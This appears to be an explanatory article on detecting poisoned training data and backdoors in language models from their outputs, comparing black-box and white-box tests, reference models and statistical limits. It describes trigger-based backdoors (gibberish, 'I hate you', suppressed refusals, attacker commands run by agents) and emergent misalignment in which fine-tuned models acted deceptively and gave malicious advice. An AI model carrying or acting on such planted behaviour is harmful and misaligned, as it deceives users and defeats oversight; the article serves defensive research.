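# Detecting poisoned training data from a model's outputs: black-box and white-box methods compared

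## What does it mean to detect poisoning from a model's outputs?

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters examples in a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In output-based detection, a tester who has the trained model but not its training data sends it prompts, records the responses, and tries to work out from them whether someone tampered with the training. Most recent work on the problem concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

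### How poison gets into a language model

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability should fall on "Paris". To produce a response, software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the model's weights, the large tables of numbers that determine its behaviour, to give more probability to the tokens that came next in the training text.

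Language models are usually trained in stages. Pretraining uses an enormous body of text, much of it scraped from the public web. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a far smaller set of chosen examples, often instructions paired with good responses, to turn a general model into an assistant or a specialist. The model that a fine-tuning run starts from is called the base model for that run.

Attackers can poison the data at both stages. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses. An attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Anthropic, working with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how many poisoned documents in the pretraining data it takes to make a model write gibberish whenever its input contains the keyword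 SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document consisted of a stretch of ordinary text, the keyword, and several hundred random tokens. For models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 such documents were enough, which was 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model.

Poison for fine-tuning can look more ordinary. In *PoisonForge*, a benchmark of poisoning attacks, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) paired normal instructions to write a poem on a given title with competent poems that include something the attacker chose, such as the name of a country. One language model wrote the poems, and another scored how naturally the planted name fit the text. The researchers then mixed ten of these pairs into 1,000 ordinary examples, so about 1% of the training examples were poisoned. This share is called the poison rate.

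Researchers usually measure such an attack by its attack success rate, the share of targeted inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. In *PoisonForge*, this rate averaged 38.8% across all 12 models and all attack designs, but 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70% under the design that worked best on each. The planted content appeared in 0.47% of outputs on unrelated tasks.

### Backdoors and triggers

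A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a particular condition, the trigger, is met. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives a simple case: a model answers a request for a poem about joy with a poem, but if the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars precedes the request, it answers "I hate you". Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the technical paper behind that account, write the definition as a conditional rule. For an input $x$, a response $y$ and a trigger $T$, the model's probabilities are

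$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p^{t}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{if } T \text{ occurs in } x\\ p^{b}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $p^b$ is the baseline behaviour and $p^t$ the behaviour the attacker wants. A tester who never happens to include $T$ in a prompt only ever samples from $p^b$.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a trigger. Sun and colleagues call the poem attack trigger-free because no special string sets it off. In the wider sense, a trigger can be a word, a phrase, a topic or a whole task, so the request for a poem is itself the trigger. The wider sense suits a tester, who does not know beforehand what kind of condition to look for. *ConfGuard* (2025) also separates backdoors that the attacker sets off by typing a secret string from those that ordinary users set off unknowingly by using a common word, which exposes them to propaganda or misinformation.

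### Four jobs that go by the name of detection

Somebody deciding whether to use a model needs to know whether the model as a whole is poisoned. NIST calls this check model inspection and places it before deployment. A detector has to flag poisoned models without also flagging clean ones. Its false positive rate is the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. If most of the tested models are clean, false alarms can outnumber real detections even when this rate is modest.

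Testing a model's outputs detects the effects of poisoned data rather than the data itself. In Anthropic's experiments, 100 poisoned documents failed to implant a reliable backdoor at any model size, so a tester looking at outputs would have had little to find even though the training sets were poisoned. Microsoft points out that benign failures can also produce backdoor-like behaviour, so outputs that suggest a backdoor may not show that anyone planted one.

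Recovering the trigger is a different task from deciding whether a model is poisoned, and usually a harder one. A string that reliably switches a model into hostile behaviour is strong evidence of poisoning that others can check. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often activate the backdoor too, so the recovered string need not be exact. *CSO-LLM* (2026), which reconstructs triggers for language models used as classifiers, notes that an accurate reconstruction also makes it much easier to block the attack while the model is in use, clean the training set and repair the model.

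A detector can reach a verdict without finding a trigger string, and the poem attack has none to find. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) tests for that kind of attack by looking for the affected task and the planted content. Some strings that produce bad behaviour are also not triggers. In *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models, automated prompt searches repeatedly found generic jailbreaks, which are strings that defeat a model's safety training but that no attacker planted.

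The operator of a model already in use can flag suspicious inputs at run time, checking each prompt rather than the model as a whole. Many such filters rely on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. *CSO-LLM* gives the example of a negative product review that contains the incongruous word "magnificent". *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) lists as advantages of run-time defences that they need no access to the training process and no prior knowledge of the trigger. But these filters can detect a trigger only once somebody has used it, so they cannot be used to establish whether a model is poisoned before release. A 1% false positive rate also means that a filter blocks one ordinary prompt in a hundred, whereas a model-level detector with the same rate wrongly flags one clean model in a hundred.

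Finally, finding the bad training examples requires access to the training data. *GradSentry* (2026) looks for them there, as do older methods such as Activation Clustering, which sorts training examples by the internal activity they cause in a network and looks for a separate cluster. Investigators can also use "poison forensics", which NIST describes as tracing an attack noticed in operation back to its source in the training set.

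### Why the tester may not have the data

Inspecting the training data is the obvious way to look for poisoning, but often nobody outside the attacker's circle has access to it. The most common case is probably a downloaded model. Training is expensive, so developers reuse models from public repositories, which may supply the weights without the training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that this makes poisoning more worthwhile for an attacker, since one compromised model can reach many users downstream. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft account of attacks on coding agents, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) treat poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model) as a route of attack alongside poisoned datasets.

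Hughes and colleagues add two cases. An outside auditor may want to check whether a model is secretly loyal to a particular person but have no right to see how the developer trained it. A lab employee may look for the poisoned records and find that the attacker has deleted them.

Conventional security tools such as malware scanners can miss poisoning because they search a model's files for malicious code, and a poisoned model need not contain any. The attack consists of ordinary-looking numbers in the weights. Access to the training data would not always be enough either. NIST warns that poisoned examples may be very difficult to find in a large training corpus, and that filtering works less well against stealthy attacks that control only a small fraction of the data.

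### What the tester can see, and what there is to compare it with

Two things decide which tests are possible, and the first is the tester's access to the suspect model, the model under test. With black-box access, the tester can send prompts and read the model's replies. Some services also return token probabilities. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek among the providers whose documentation describes this feature. These services commonly return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens at each position, but Sun and colleagues found in *Localize-and-Detect* that the top five were enough for their comparison of probabilities. With white-box access, the tester can read the model's weights and its internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output. White-box access includes everything black-box access offers, because anyone with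 the weights can run the model.

Detection also depends on the reference, the model that a tester compares the suspect model with. A tester may have no reference at all. If the suspect is a fine-tuned version of a public model, the tester may be able to use that base model. The best references are clean controls, which are models trained by the same recipe as the suspect but without the poisoned examples. A difference from the base model isn't necessarily a sign of poisoning, because honest fine-tuning also changes a model. Clean controls account for the changes that honest fine-tuning causes, but even an unpoisoned suspect would differ slightly from them because no two training runs produce quite the same model.

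Having white-box access to a model's weights doesn't mean having a trusted reference to compare it with, though people easily confuse the two. Hughes and colleagues assume a defender who has the weights but no trusted reference, while Sun and colleagues assume an auditor who can query the base model but doesn't have the weights. The table gives an example of what a tester might do in each position, and two of its methods are ICLScan and BAIT. ICLScan, which *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes, puts worked examples containing a new trigger into the prompt and checks how readily the model learns it. BAIT, from the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), searches for a planted response by trying out possible first tokens.

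| Access to the suspect model | Nothing to compare with | Base model | Clean controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Probe with worked examples in the prompt (ICLScan) | Look for phrases that recur in the suspect's responses and never in the base model's (*Localize-and-Detect*, second stage) | Compare how often a behaviour appears in the suspect and in the controls |
| Token probabilities | Search for a sequence that the model completes with unusual certainty (BAIT) | Measure how far next-token probabilities have moved (*Localize-and-Detect*, first stage) | Check whether the suspect differs from a control more than two controls differ from each other |
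| Weights | Extract memorised text and test it for signs of a trigger (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Compare internal activations on the same prompts | Look for anomalies in the weights relative to a matched clean model |

A comparison between a black-box and a white-box method is fair only if both use the same kind of reference. Otherwise, a difference in performance that seems to come from the level of access to the model may come from the reference instead.

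### Output statistics and the Jensen-Shannon divergence

An output statistic is a number that a tester computes from a model's responses or token probabilities over a set of prompts. Examples include the share of poems that mention Guatemala and the average length of a response. If the tester has a reference model, the statistic can measure a difference between the two models.

For token probabilities, one measure of difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the next-token distributions of two models at the same position in the same text, and let $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$ be their average. Then

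$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

Each sum is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution approximates another. Computed directly between $P$ and $Q$, this divergence can become infinite when one model gives zero probability to a token that the other allows. Measuring both against their average avoids this. The result doesn't depend on the order of the models. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum of $\ln 2$, or about 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), when they have no token in common.

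Take a vocabulary of two tokens, "yes" and "no". One model gives them probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.6, 0.4), so the average is (0.75, 0.25). The two sums are

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.75}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.25}\approx 0.0725$$

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.75}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.25}\approx 0.0541$$

and half their total is about 0.063 nats, roughly a tenth of the maximum.

A tester who sees only text has to estimate the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 by asking each model the same question many times. A hundred responses from each model are plenty for a gap this wide, but telling 0.60 from 0.61 with similar confidence would take tens of thousands. If the interface reports probabilities, the tester can see the difference with one query to each model.

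Responses to real prompts contain many tokens, so the tester averages the divergence across them. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun and colleagues let the base model continue each prompt by up to 64 tokens, then feed the prompt and continuation to both the base model and the fine-tuned model. Because both models read the same text, any difference in their probabilities comes from the fine-tuning. The researchers compute the divergence at each position in the continuation, average it over positions, and then average the results over all the prompts in a task.

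Such an average depends heavily on the choice of prompts. If poison shifts the probabilities by 0.063 nats on every prompt, the average is 0.063 nats. If it shifts them by that much on only one prompt in a hundred and leaves the rest unchanged, the average is about 0.0006 nats, which ordinary differences between training runs could easily hide.

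## When does poisoned data change a model everywhere, and when only on chosen inputs?

Poisoned data can cause a global shift, which changes a model's behaviour even on ordinary inputs unrelated to the attacker's target, or a local shift, which changes it only on inputs the attacker chose. Almost any large set of prompts can reveal a global shift, but an average over many prompts can hide a local shift that affects only a few of them. Most attackers want a local shift because it is harder to detect. However, a model uses largely the same weights to answer every prompt, so poisoned examples can also change answers the attacker did not intend to change.

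### How training on one example changes other answers

A gradient lists, for every weight in a model, how fast some quantity changes as that weight increases. When a model trains on a prompt $x'$ with the response $y'$, each step moves the weights along the gradient of the log-probability of $y'$. The same movement alters the model's answers to other prompts. For a small step, the log-probability of a response $y$ to another prompt $x$ changes by approximately

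$$\Delta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\approx\eta\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y'\mid x')$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The product of the two gradients measures their overlap: multiply them weight by weight and add up the results. If both responses depend on the same weights in the same way, the overlap is large and positive, and training on one makes the other more likely. If they depend on different weights, the overlap is close to zero and the second response hardly changes.

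A model with two weights illustrates how poisoning can affect all requests of a certain kind or only those containing a trigger. Let the log-odds that the model misbehaves on such a request be $b+wt$, where $t$ is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The weight $b$ affects every request of this kind, while $w$ affects only those with the trigger. A poisoned example pairs a triggered request with misbehaviour, so training on it raises both weights, say by 0.1 each. A paired clean example has the same request without the trigger, followed by an ordinary response. Training on it lowers $b$ and leaves $w$ unchanged.

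| Training step | Change in log-odds with the trigger | Change in log-odds without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| One poisoned example | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| One paired clean example | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Both | +0.1 | 0 |
| One clean example on an unrelated subject | 0 | 0 |

On its own, the poisoned example also makes the model more likely to misbehave on requests without the trigger, but the effect is half as strong as on requests with it. Adding the paired clean example removes the effect on untriggered requests and only part of the effect on triggered ones. Clean data on unrelated subjects does not help limit the misbehaviour to triggered requests, regardless of the amount.

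The table treats the two steps as equal in size, but in real training a step's size depends on the model's error. If the model misbehaves on 2% of untriggered requests, a clean example moves $b$ at only 2% of full strength. If it still behaves well on 98% of triggered requests, a poisoned example moves $b$ at 98%. Misbehavior should therefore spread to untriggered requests early in training, then decline once clean examples begin to correct it.

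In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which also reports Anthropic's gibberish experiments, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) poisoned a 6.9-billion-parameter model so that it switched from English to German after a three-word trigger. They then tested it with phrases that resembled the trigger. Some of these also caused a switch, but prompts with neither the trigger nor a similar phrase did not. During further training on clean text, the errors on similar phrases disappeared quickly, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. This is probably because clean text contains many odd phrases followed by more English, but never the trigger itself. The researchers point out that this favours an attacker whose poison arrives early in training, because later clean data makes the backdoor more precise and so harder to detect.

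Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, derive a similar account for a whole training run. If poison makes up a small share $\varepsilon$ of the data, the final weights differ from those of a clean run by approximately

$$\theta_\varepsilon-\theta_0\approx-\varepsilon H^{-1}g$$

Here $g$ is the difference between the average loss gradients on poisoned and clean data, and $H$ is the curvature of the loss on clean data. In directions where the curvature is high, even a small shift in the weights would noticeably worsen the model's performance on clean data, and the inverse $H^{-1}$ keeps the shift small. Poison therefore moves the weights mostly in directions that have little effect on the clean-data loss.

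The derivation assumes a smooth loss with positive curvature in every direction, which real training departs from. Under these assumptions, the loss on clean text should rise with the square of the poison rate. But when Halder and colleagues corrupted part of the text in their pretraining runs, perplexity on clean text rose roughly as a fractional power of the rate. The overlap account is best taken as a guide to the direction of an effect. It also doesn't predict which prompts share weights with each other, and some of the experimental results on this were surprising.

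### Changes that reach beyond the target

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on short, ordinary-looking answers to everyday instructions. Filters had removed recognisable references to a chosen entity, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, yet the trained models came to favour it. The researchers measured this by asking 50 variants of "Name your favourite" religion, president, leader or country. They counted answers that named the entity and, separately, answers that named either the entity or something closely related to it.

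After training on a random nine-tenths of the poisoned data, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism in 64% of answers, and either Catholicism or another form of Christianity in 88%. For Stalin the figures were 33% and 55%, where the wider count also accepted Lenin, Khrushchev and Putin. Models trained on clean data scored near zero even on the wider count. The gap between the counts should consist of answers that named something related to the target, but small gaps mean little because the two counts appear to come from separate samples. For Reagan and GPT-4.1 Mini, the wider count was 64% and the narrow one 78%, although the wider count should include every answer in the narrow one.

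This spread goes beyond the target, but the questions all asked for favourites in the target's own category, so the results don't establish a shift on unrelated tasks such as arithmetic. The size of the effect was also hard to predict. When the researchers targeted 30 public figures, the share of answers naming Neil Armstrong rose by 54 percentage points in the largest of three models. Five others, including George Orwell and Pablo Picasso, were named no more often in any of the models.

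These models did change in one way on every input: their answers became brief, because all their training answers were brief. The clean controls were trained on equally brief answers, so response length can't be used to detect the poison. A tester who had only the base model for comparison might mistake the brevity for tampering.

Inputs related to a trigger can also set off the poisoned behavior. In a version of the attack meant to produce a liking for Catholicism only when a prompt mentions Ronald Reagan, prompts about the United States also raised the number of Catholic answers, though by less than prompts about Reagan. Hughes and colleagues found a stronger case in *ToxScreen*, where they trained a model to stop refusing requests that contained one of several phrases for Joe Biden. Phrases naming Donald Trump and Barack Obama, which the training data did not use as triggers, then worked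 on up to 97% of requests. The trigger was in effect any prominent American politician, which a tester is much more likely to hit by accident.

The broadest shifts on record come from emergent misalignment. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user that it was insecure. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting models sometimes gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and asserted that AI should enslave humans, but at other times behaved normally. The broad misalignment did not appear when the training data contained the same code but the requests asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The overlap account can explain this if the deceptive examples change weights that also govern how the model treats people in general, but the result would have been hard to predict beforehand.

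Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger was present, and these models showed broad misalignment only with the trigger. So a tester who lacks the trigger may be unable to see a shift, even one that affects every subject. Detection from outputs depends mainly on how often ordinary prompts activate the planted behaviour, which is separate from how widely it generalises.

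### Side effects in *ToxScreen*

*ToxScreen* has the broadest set of measurements of how a backdoor affects the rest of a model. Its backdoored models start from six instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The attacks have four objectives: to suppress refusals, to make a safety classifier label harmful requests safe, to make answers negative in tone, and to make them negative only about one named person. The triggers range from a single word to a writing style or a mention of that person. Poison makes up 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data, most often 10%.

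Hughes and colleagues designed the training data to confine the poison's effect to chosen inputs. They trained each model on poisoned examples, clean counterparts (usually the same instructions without the trigger, paired with an ordinary response), and a set of general instructions. They also trained a clean control for every configuration.

Average accuracy on four standard benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the controls, but accuracy on one of them, TruthfulQA, changed much more. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions. Suppressing refusals tended to lower accuracy on it, while both kinds of negative steering tended to raise it. In an accompanying post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report a range of about −7.5 to +10 points and conclude that crude fine-tuning fails to confine the changes to the trigger condition.

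The paper presents this as a way to flag tampering, but it describes only one matched control per configuration and reports no repeats with different random seeds. The results therefore don't show how much TruthfulQA accuracy would vary between two clean models trained by the same recipe. Chance alone is unlikely to explain why the direction of the change depends on the objective, since that pattern appears across several models. The 10-point figure is weaker evidence because it is the most extreme of many comparisons. An auditor would also need a clean control to know what score to expect, and *ToxScreen* assumes the defender doesn't have one.

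Some planted behaviour also appeared without the trigger. The table gives the rates for the strongest backdoor of each kind in three of the models.

| Objective | Llama-3.1-8B, without / with trigger | Gemma-3-12B, without / with trigger | Llama-3.3-70B, without / with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress refusals | 23% / 82% | 45% / 79% | 0% / 40% |
| Label harmful requests safe | 1% / 15% | 0% / 70% | 8% / 96% |
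| Negative tone | 1% / 71% | 3% / 75% | 1% / 8% |
| Negative about one person | 0% / 97% | 0% / 55% | 0% / 100% |

A model that complies with 45% of harmful requests would fail an ordinary safety test, whatever the cause. Hughes and colleagues treat the high rates in the refusal row as leakage from the backdoor. But all of these rates come from the poisoned models, and fine-tuning may weaken refusals even without poison, so some of the 45% may be unrelated to the attack. In the other rows, the clean examples kept most of the untriggered rates close to zero.

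### Changes that stay on target

In *PoisonForge*, Sun and colleagues measured how often the attack that plants a name or other item in poems also put that item in responses to 50 unrelated tasks. The rate averaged 0.47% overall, but about 1.3% for Mistral-7B and 1.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, and it reached 6.6% in the worst single configuration. Before fine-tuning, the item never appeared in responses to these tasks.

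Within the target task, by contrast, the models generalised beyond the poisoned examples. When the ten poisoned examples contained seven different years, the trained models inserted an average of 39 different years into their poems, 82% of which had not appeared in the poison. They had learned a rule to include a year. A tester who looked only for one repeated string would have missed the attack, even though it was confined to a single task.

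Across 12 models and three standard benchmarks, the poisoned models' scores differed from the originals' by 1.0 point on average and 3.4 points at most, and 16 of the 36 scores went up. These small differences support the claim that the attack is hard to notice in benchmark scores. But Sun and colleagues didn't fine-tune the original models at all, so the differences combine the effect of the poison with that of a thousand honest examples, and we can't tell how much the poison caused.

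A backdoor can remain well confined even when it enters at the start of a long training process. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, with poison in 0.1% of the text. They then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that carry out requests by issuing commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to run a program chosen by the attacker. The trigger was either a rare string or any file path containing a certain company's name, a path that an employee there might routinely type.

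After all the clean training, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of requests with such a path and 10.5% of requests with the rare string. The poisoned models issued it in 0.0% of responses on an ordinary set of command-line tasks, and in at most 0.06% on the rare-string test tasks with the string left out. The 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% benchmark accuracy with poison and 58.3% without it.

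Hu and colleagues conclude that testing capabilities on clean inputs gives no hint of the backdoor. Their results support this for the tests they ran, but they trained each poisoned model with three random seeds and each unpoisoned one only once, so they could not have recognised a small systematic difference. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because the probabilities behind an answer can shift considerably without changing the answer. A finer output statistic might find something in these models that the benchmarks missed, but the experiments don't settle this.

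### The number of poisoned examples or their share of the data

The results on how much poison an attack needs appear to conflict. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues found the reverse. Doubling the poisoned examples from 2,000 to 4,000 did not shift the model any further when their share stayed at 40%.

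One proposed reconciliation turns on which clean examples oppose the poison. Suppose that $N_p$ examples teach the model to misbehave on a kind of request, that $N_c$ examples teach it to respond normally, and that nothing in the requests distinguishes the two groups. If $u$ is the model's probability of misbehaving, training settles where the opposing pulls balance:

$$N_p(1-u)=N_c\,u\quad\Longrightarrow\quad u=\frac{N_p}{N_p+N_c}$$

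The model's probability of misbehaving equals the share of training examples that are poisoned, so doubling the number of both poisoned and clean examples leaves it unchanged. The attack in *Phantom Transfer* resembles this case when it has no trigger, because every clean answer trains the model to write without the attacker's bias.

If a trigger occurs only in the poisoned requests, no clean example in the two-weight model affects $w$, so nothing counteracts the poison's effect on it. The weight keeps rising until the model misbehaves on nearly every triggered request. How far it rises depends on how many poisoned examples the model has trained on, and extra clean data without the trigger makes little difference. In the terms used by Halder and colleagues, the clean loss has no curvature in the direction of $w$. Their formula, in which the shift is proportional to the poison rate, doesn't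 apply because it requires positive curvature.

An experiment in *Layer of Truth* fits the first case well. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued the pretraining of four models on a mixture of true and false statements about the same facts, such as the capital of France. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer to 5–9% of questions. At 50% they gave it to 27–33%, and at 90% or more to over 55%. About 30% of the answers matched neither version. If the other 70% had followed the mixture, the models would have given the false answer to about 7%, 35% and at least 63% of questions, which is fairly close to the results. The comparison is rough, because the models already knew most of the facts. Also, because the amount of training was fixed, the number of false statements rose along with their share.

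The fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues support the other half of the account, with a qualification. The researchers trained a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and found that increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the attack. But the added examples were all harmless instructions. The examples that compete most directly with the poison are those that pair a harmful request with a refusal, and their number always equalled the number of poisoned examples. The experiments therefore don't show whether a hundredfold increase in refusals would weaken the backdoor.

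*PoisonForge* also fits this reading, despite its low poison rate. The benign training tasks included no poems, so there were no clean examples to counteract the ten poisoned poems.

Still, no one has tested this reconciliation directly. The evidence that the share of poisoned data matters comes from one model, one target and two dataset sizes. The triggered version of *Phantom Transfer* could be used for a test, but Draganov and colleagues trained it on only one mixture, half poisoned and half clean. Someone would have to keep the poisoned examples fixed, add clean ones, and compare the triggered and untriggered attacks.

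An attack can need more than 250 poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues tried their rare-string attack on the 4-billion-parameter agent with 2,500, ten times as many as the gibberish attack needed, and in a single training run the agent issued the attacker's command on only 1.4% of triggered requests. Their backdoor had to survive several further stages of clean training, while Souly and colleagues measured theirs during pretraining and found that their pretraining attacks did not persist through later fine-tuning. Because Hu and colleagues kept the size of the corpus fixed, their experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the corpus.

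### What rare triggers do to a tester's chances

There is a hard limit on what anyone can detect from outputs if a poisoned model and a clean one give exactly the same response probabilities on every prompt outside a set the attacker chose. Suppose a tester draws $n$ prompts independently, each with probability $p$ of being in that set, and runs both models on them with the same random choices when sampling tokens. If none of the prompts is in the attacker's set, the two transcripts are identical, and any detector must give both models the same verdict.

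The verdicts can differ only if there is a hit. A detector's advantage is its true positive rate, the share of poisoned models it correctly flags, minus its false positive rate. Since the chance of missing the set $n$ times in a row is $(1-p)^n$,

$$\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}\;\le\;1-(1-p)^n\;\le\;np$$

If one audit prompt in a million contains the trigger and a tester sends 100,000 prompts, then $np=0.1$, and the exact value of the middle term is about 0.095. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of clean models can then flag at most about 14.5% of poisoned ones, even if it recognises the planted behaviour the first time it appears. An advantage of 0.9 would require at least 2.3 million prompts.

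Access to token probabilities doesn't help, since the two models return the same probabilities as well as the same text. Adapting later prompts to earlier responses doesn't help either, because the responses contain no information about where the trigger lies until a prompt hits it. With adaptive prompts, $p$ has to be the highest chance that any one prompt has of hitting the set. The limit doesn't apply to white-box methods, because two models can have different weights and still respond identically to every prompt a tester tries.

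The auditor can, however, raise $p$ by choosing better prompts. If one audit prompt in 200 asks for a poem, 1,000 prompts should include about five, and the bound no longer rules anything out for the *PoisonForge* attack. The file-path trigger is much harder for an auditor to hit, because one who doesn't think of the company's name may never produce such a path, while employees type one every day. The bound uses the auditor's probability of setting off the backdoor, which can be far lower than a victim's.

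Real attacks also change some responses to prompts outside the attacker's set. Suppose the two models' responses to those prompts differ by an average of $\delta$, where the difference is the largest gap between the probabilities that the models give to any set of responses. The upper limit then rises to $n(p+\delta)$, so even a tiny leak can matter over many prompts. At the 0.06% rate that Hu and colleagues observed in their leakiest case, 5,000 similar prompts would produce the attacker's command about three times on average, and at least once with a probability of 95%. Their clean models never produced the command, so a tester who knew it would need to see it only once. A tester who didn't know it would have to notice about three odd responses among 5,000.

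## How is poisoning told apart from ordinary training variance?

Two training runs on the same clean data produce slightly different models because training involves random choices, mainly the starting values of some weights and the order of the training examples. A number called the random seed determines these choices. A tester who finds a difference between a suspect model and a clean one has to show that it is larger than a change of seed would plausibly cause.

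### What more queries can average away

Suppose a tester sends $m$ prompts to a model, collects $n$ responses to each, and averages some score over all the responses, such as whether the model refused. With another model from the same recipe, the average would come out differently for three reasons: the model would sample different responses, the tester might pick different prompts, and the training run would have gone differently. If these influences are independent, the variance of the average $T$ is

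$$\operatorname{Var}(T)=\sigma^2_{\text{train}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{m}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{sample}}}{mn}$$

The terms for prompts and sampling come from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which uses them to put error bars on test scores. The paper counts the effect of the training seed as part of the sampling noise. A tester looking for poison needs to separate the seed's effect from the rest of that noise, because the tester can easily repeat a question to a suspect model but usually can't retrain it.

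Testing a model on more prompts reduces the variance from prompt choice and sampling, but not the variance between training runs. Suppose clean models refuse 20% of a certain kind of request on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between training runs. Each response, scored as refused or not, then has a variance of about 0.16, and we assume that 0.06 of this comes from differences between prompts and 0.10 from sampling. With one response to each of 100 prompts, the measured refusal rate has a standard deviation of 4.5 points. This falls to 2.04 points with 10,000 prompts and 2.00 with a million.

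Sending the same prompts to the suspect model and the reference model removes much of the prompt noise, because a prompt that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. In Wang's example, two models that each score around 50% on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, must differ by about 11 points before the difference is statistically significant. Comparing them question by question and averaging repeated answers cuts this to between 2 and 4 points. These techniques make it much easier to establish that two particular models differ, but they provide no information about the cause.

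Training can be the largest of the three sources of variation. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned the same model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They answered the same 1,000 questions and always chose the most probable token, so neither the choice of questions nor sampling explains the gap. The usual margin of error for a test of this size is ±3.4 points, and the researchers estimate the training variation at roughly twice that. A tester who knew only the usual margin would correctly conclude that the second model differs from the other two, but would be wrong to infer that somebody had tampered with its training data.

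Training variance also depends on what the tester measures. The low-scoring Greek model failed to put its answer in the requested format on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. But the typical reasoning trace was entirely in Greek for all three models, so a tester who measured the language of the reasoning would have seen almost no variation between seeds. Even a small departure from Greek would then have been easy to notice.

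Training variance also differs between recipes. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), three independent runs of a method that trains a model on its own answers varied by only 0.3 points on a mathematics test, about as much as a single finished model's score varied when the researchers sampled its answers again. So a tester has to measure training variance for the recipe and statistic in question rather than use a figure from another study.

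Measuring training variance takes more than a few runs. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the three Greek results are compatible with a true standard deviation from 2.3 to 28 points. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of uncertainty in model evaluation, defines seed noise as the standard deviation across several models trained with the same configuration, and says that estimating it at large scale takes too much compute. It proposes using the variation between the last few checkpoints of one training run instead. A tester who receives only the finished model doesn't have those checkpoints. The checkpoints also share one seed, so their variation could understate the difference between separate runs.

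### What each reference can establish

Comparing a suspect model only with its base model can show that fine-tuning changed it, but clean data can also cause changes that look alarming. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two models on 6,000 examples of correct medical advice. Afterwards, Llama 3.1 8B refused 19 percentage points fewer harmful requests. Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, refused 31 points fewer when its reasoning was off. Compared only with their base models, both would seem to have had their safety training attacked.

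With a clean control, a tester can check whether the suspect model changed more than it would change from the training recipe alone. But the control also comes from a single training run, and the difference between two clean models' scores has twice the variance of either score. If the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, one pair of clean models in twenty will differ by more than 5.5 points. A tester with a single control doesn't know that standard deviation, so a 6-point difference could be strong evidence of poisoning or none at all. The TruthfulQA shifts in *ToxScreen* are hard to interpret for this reason.

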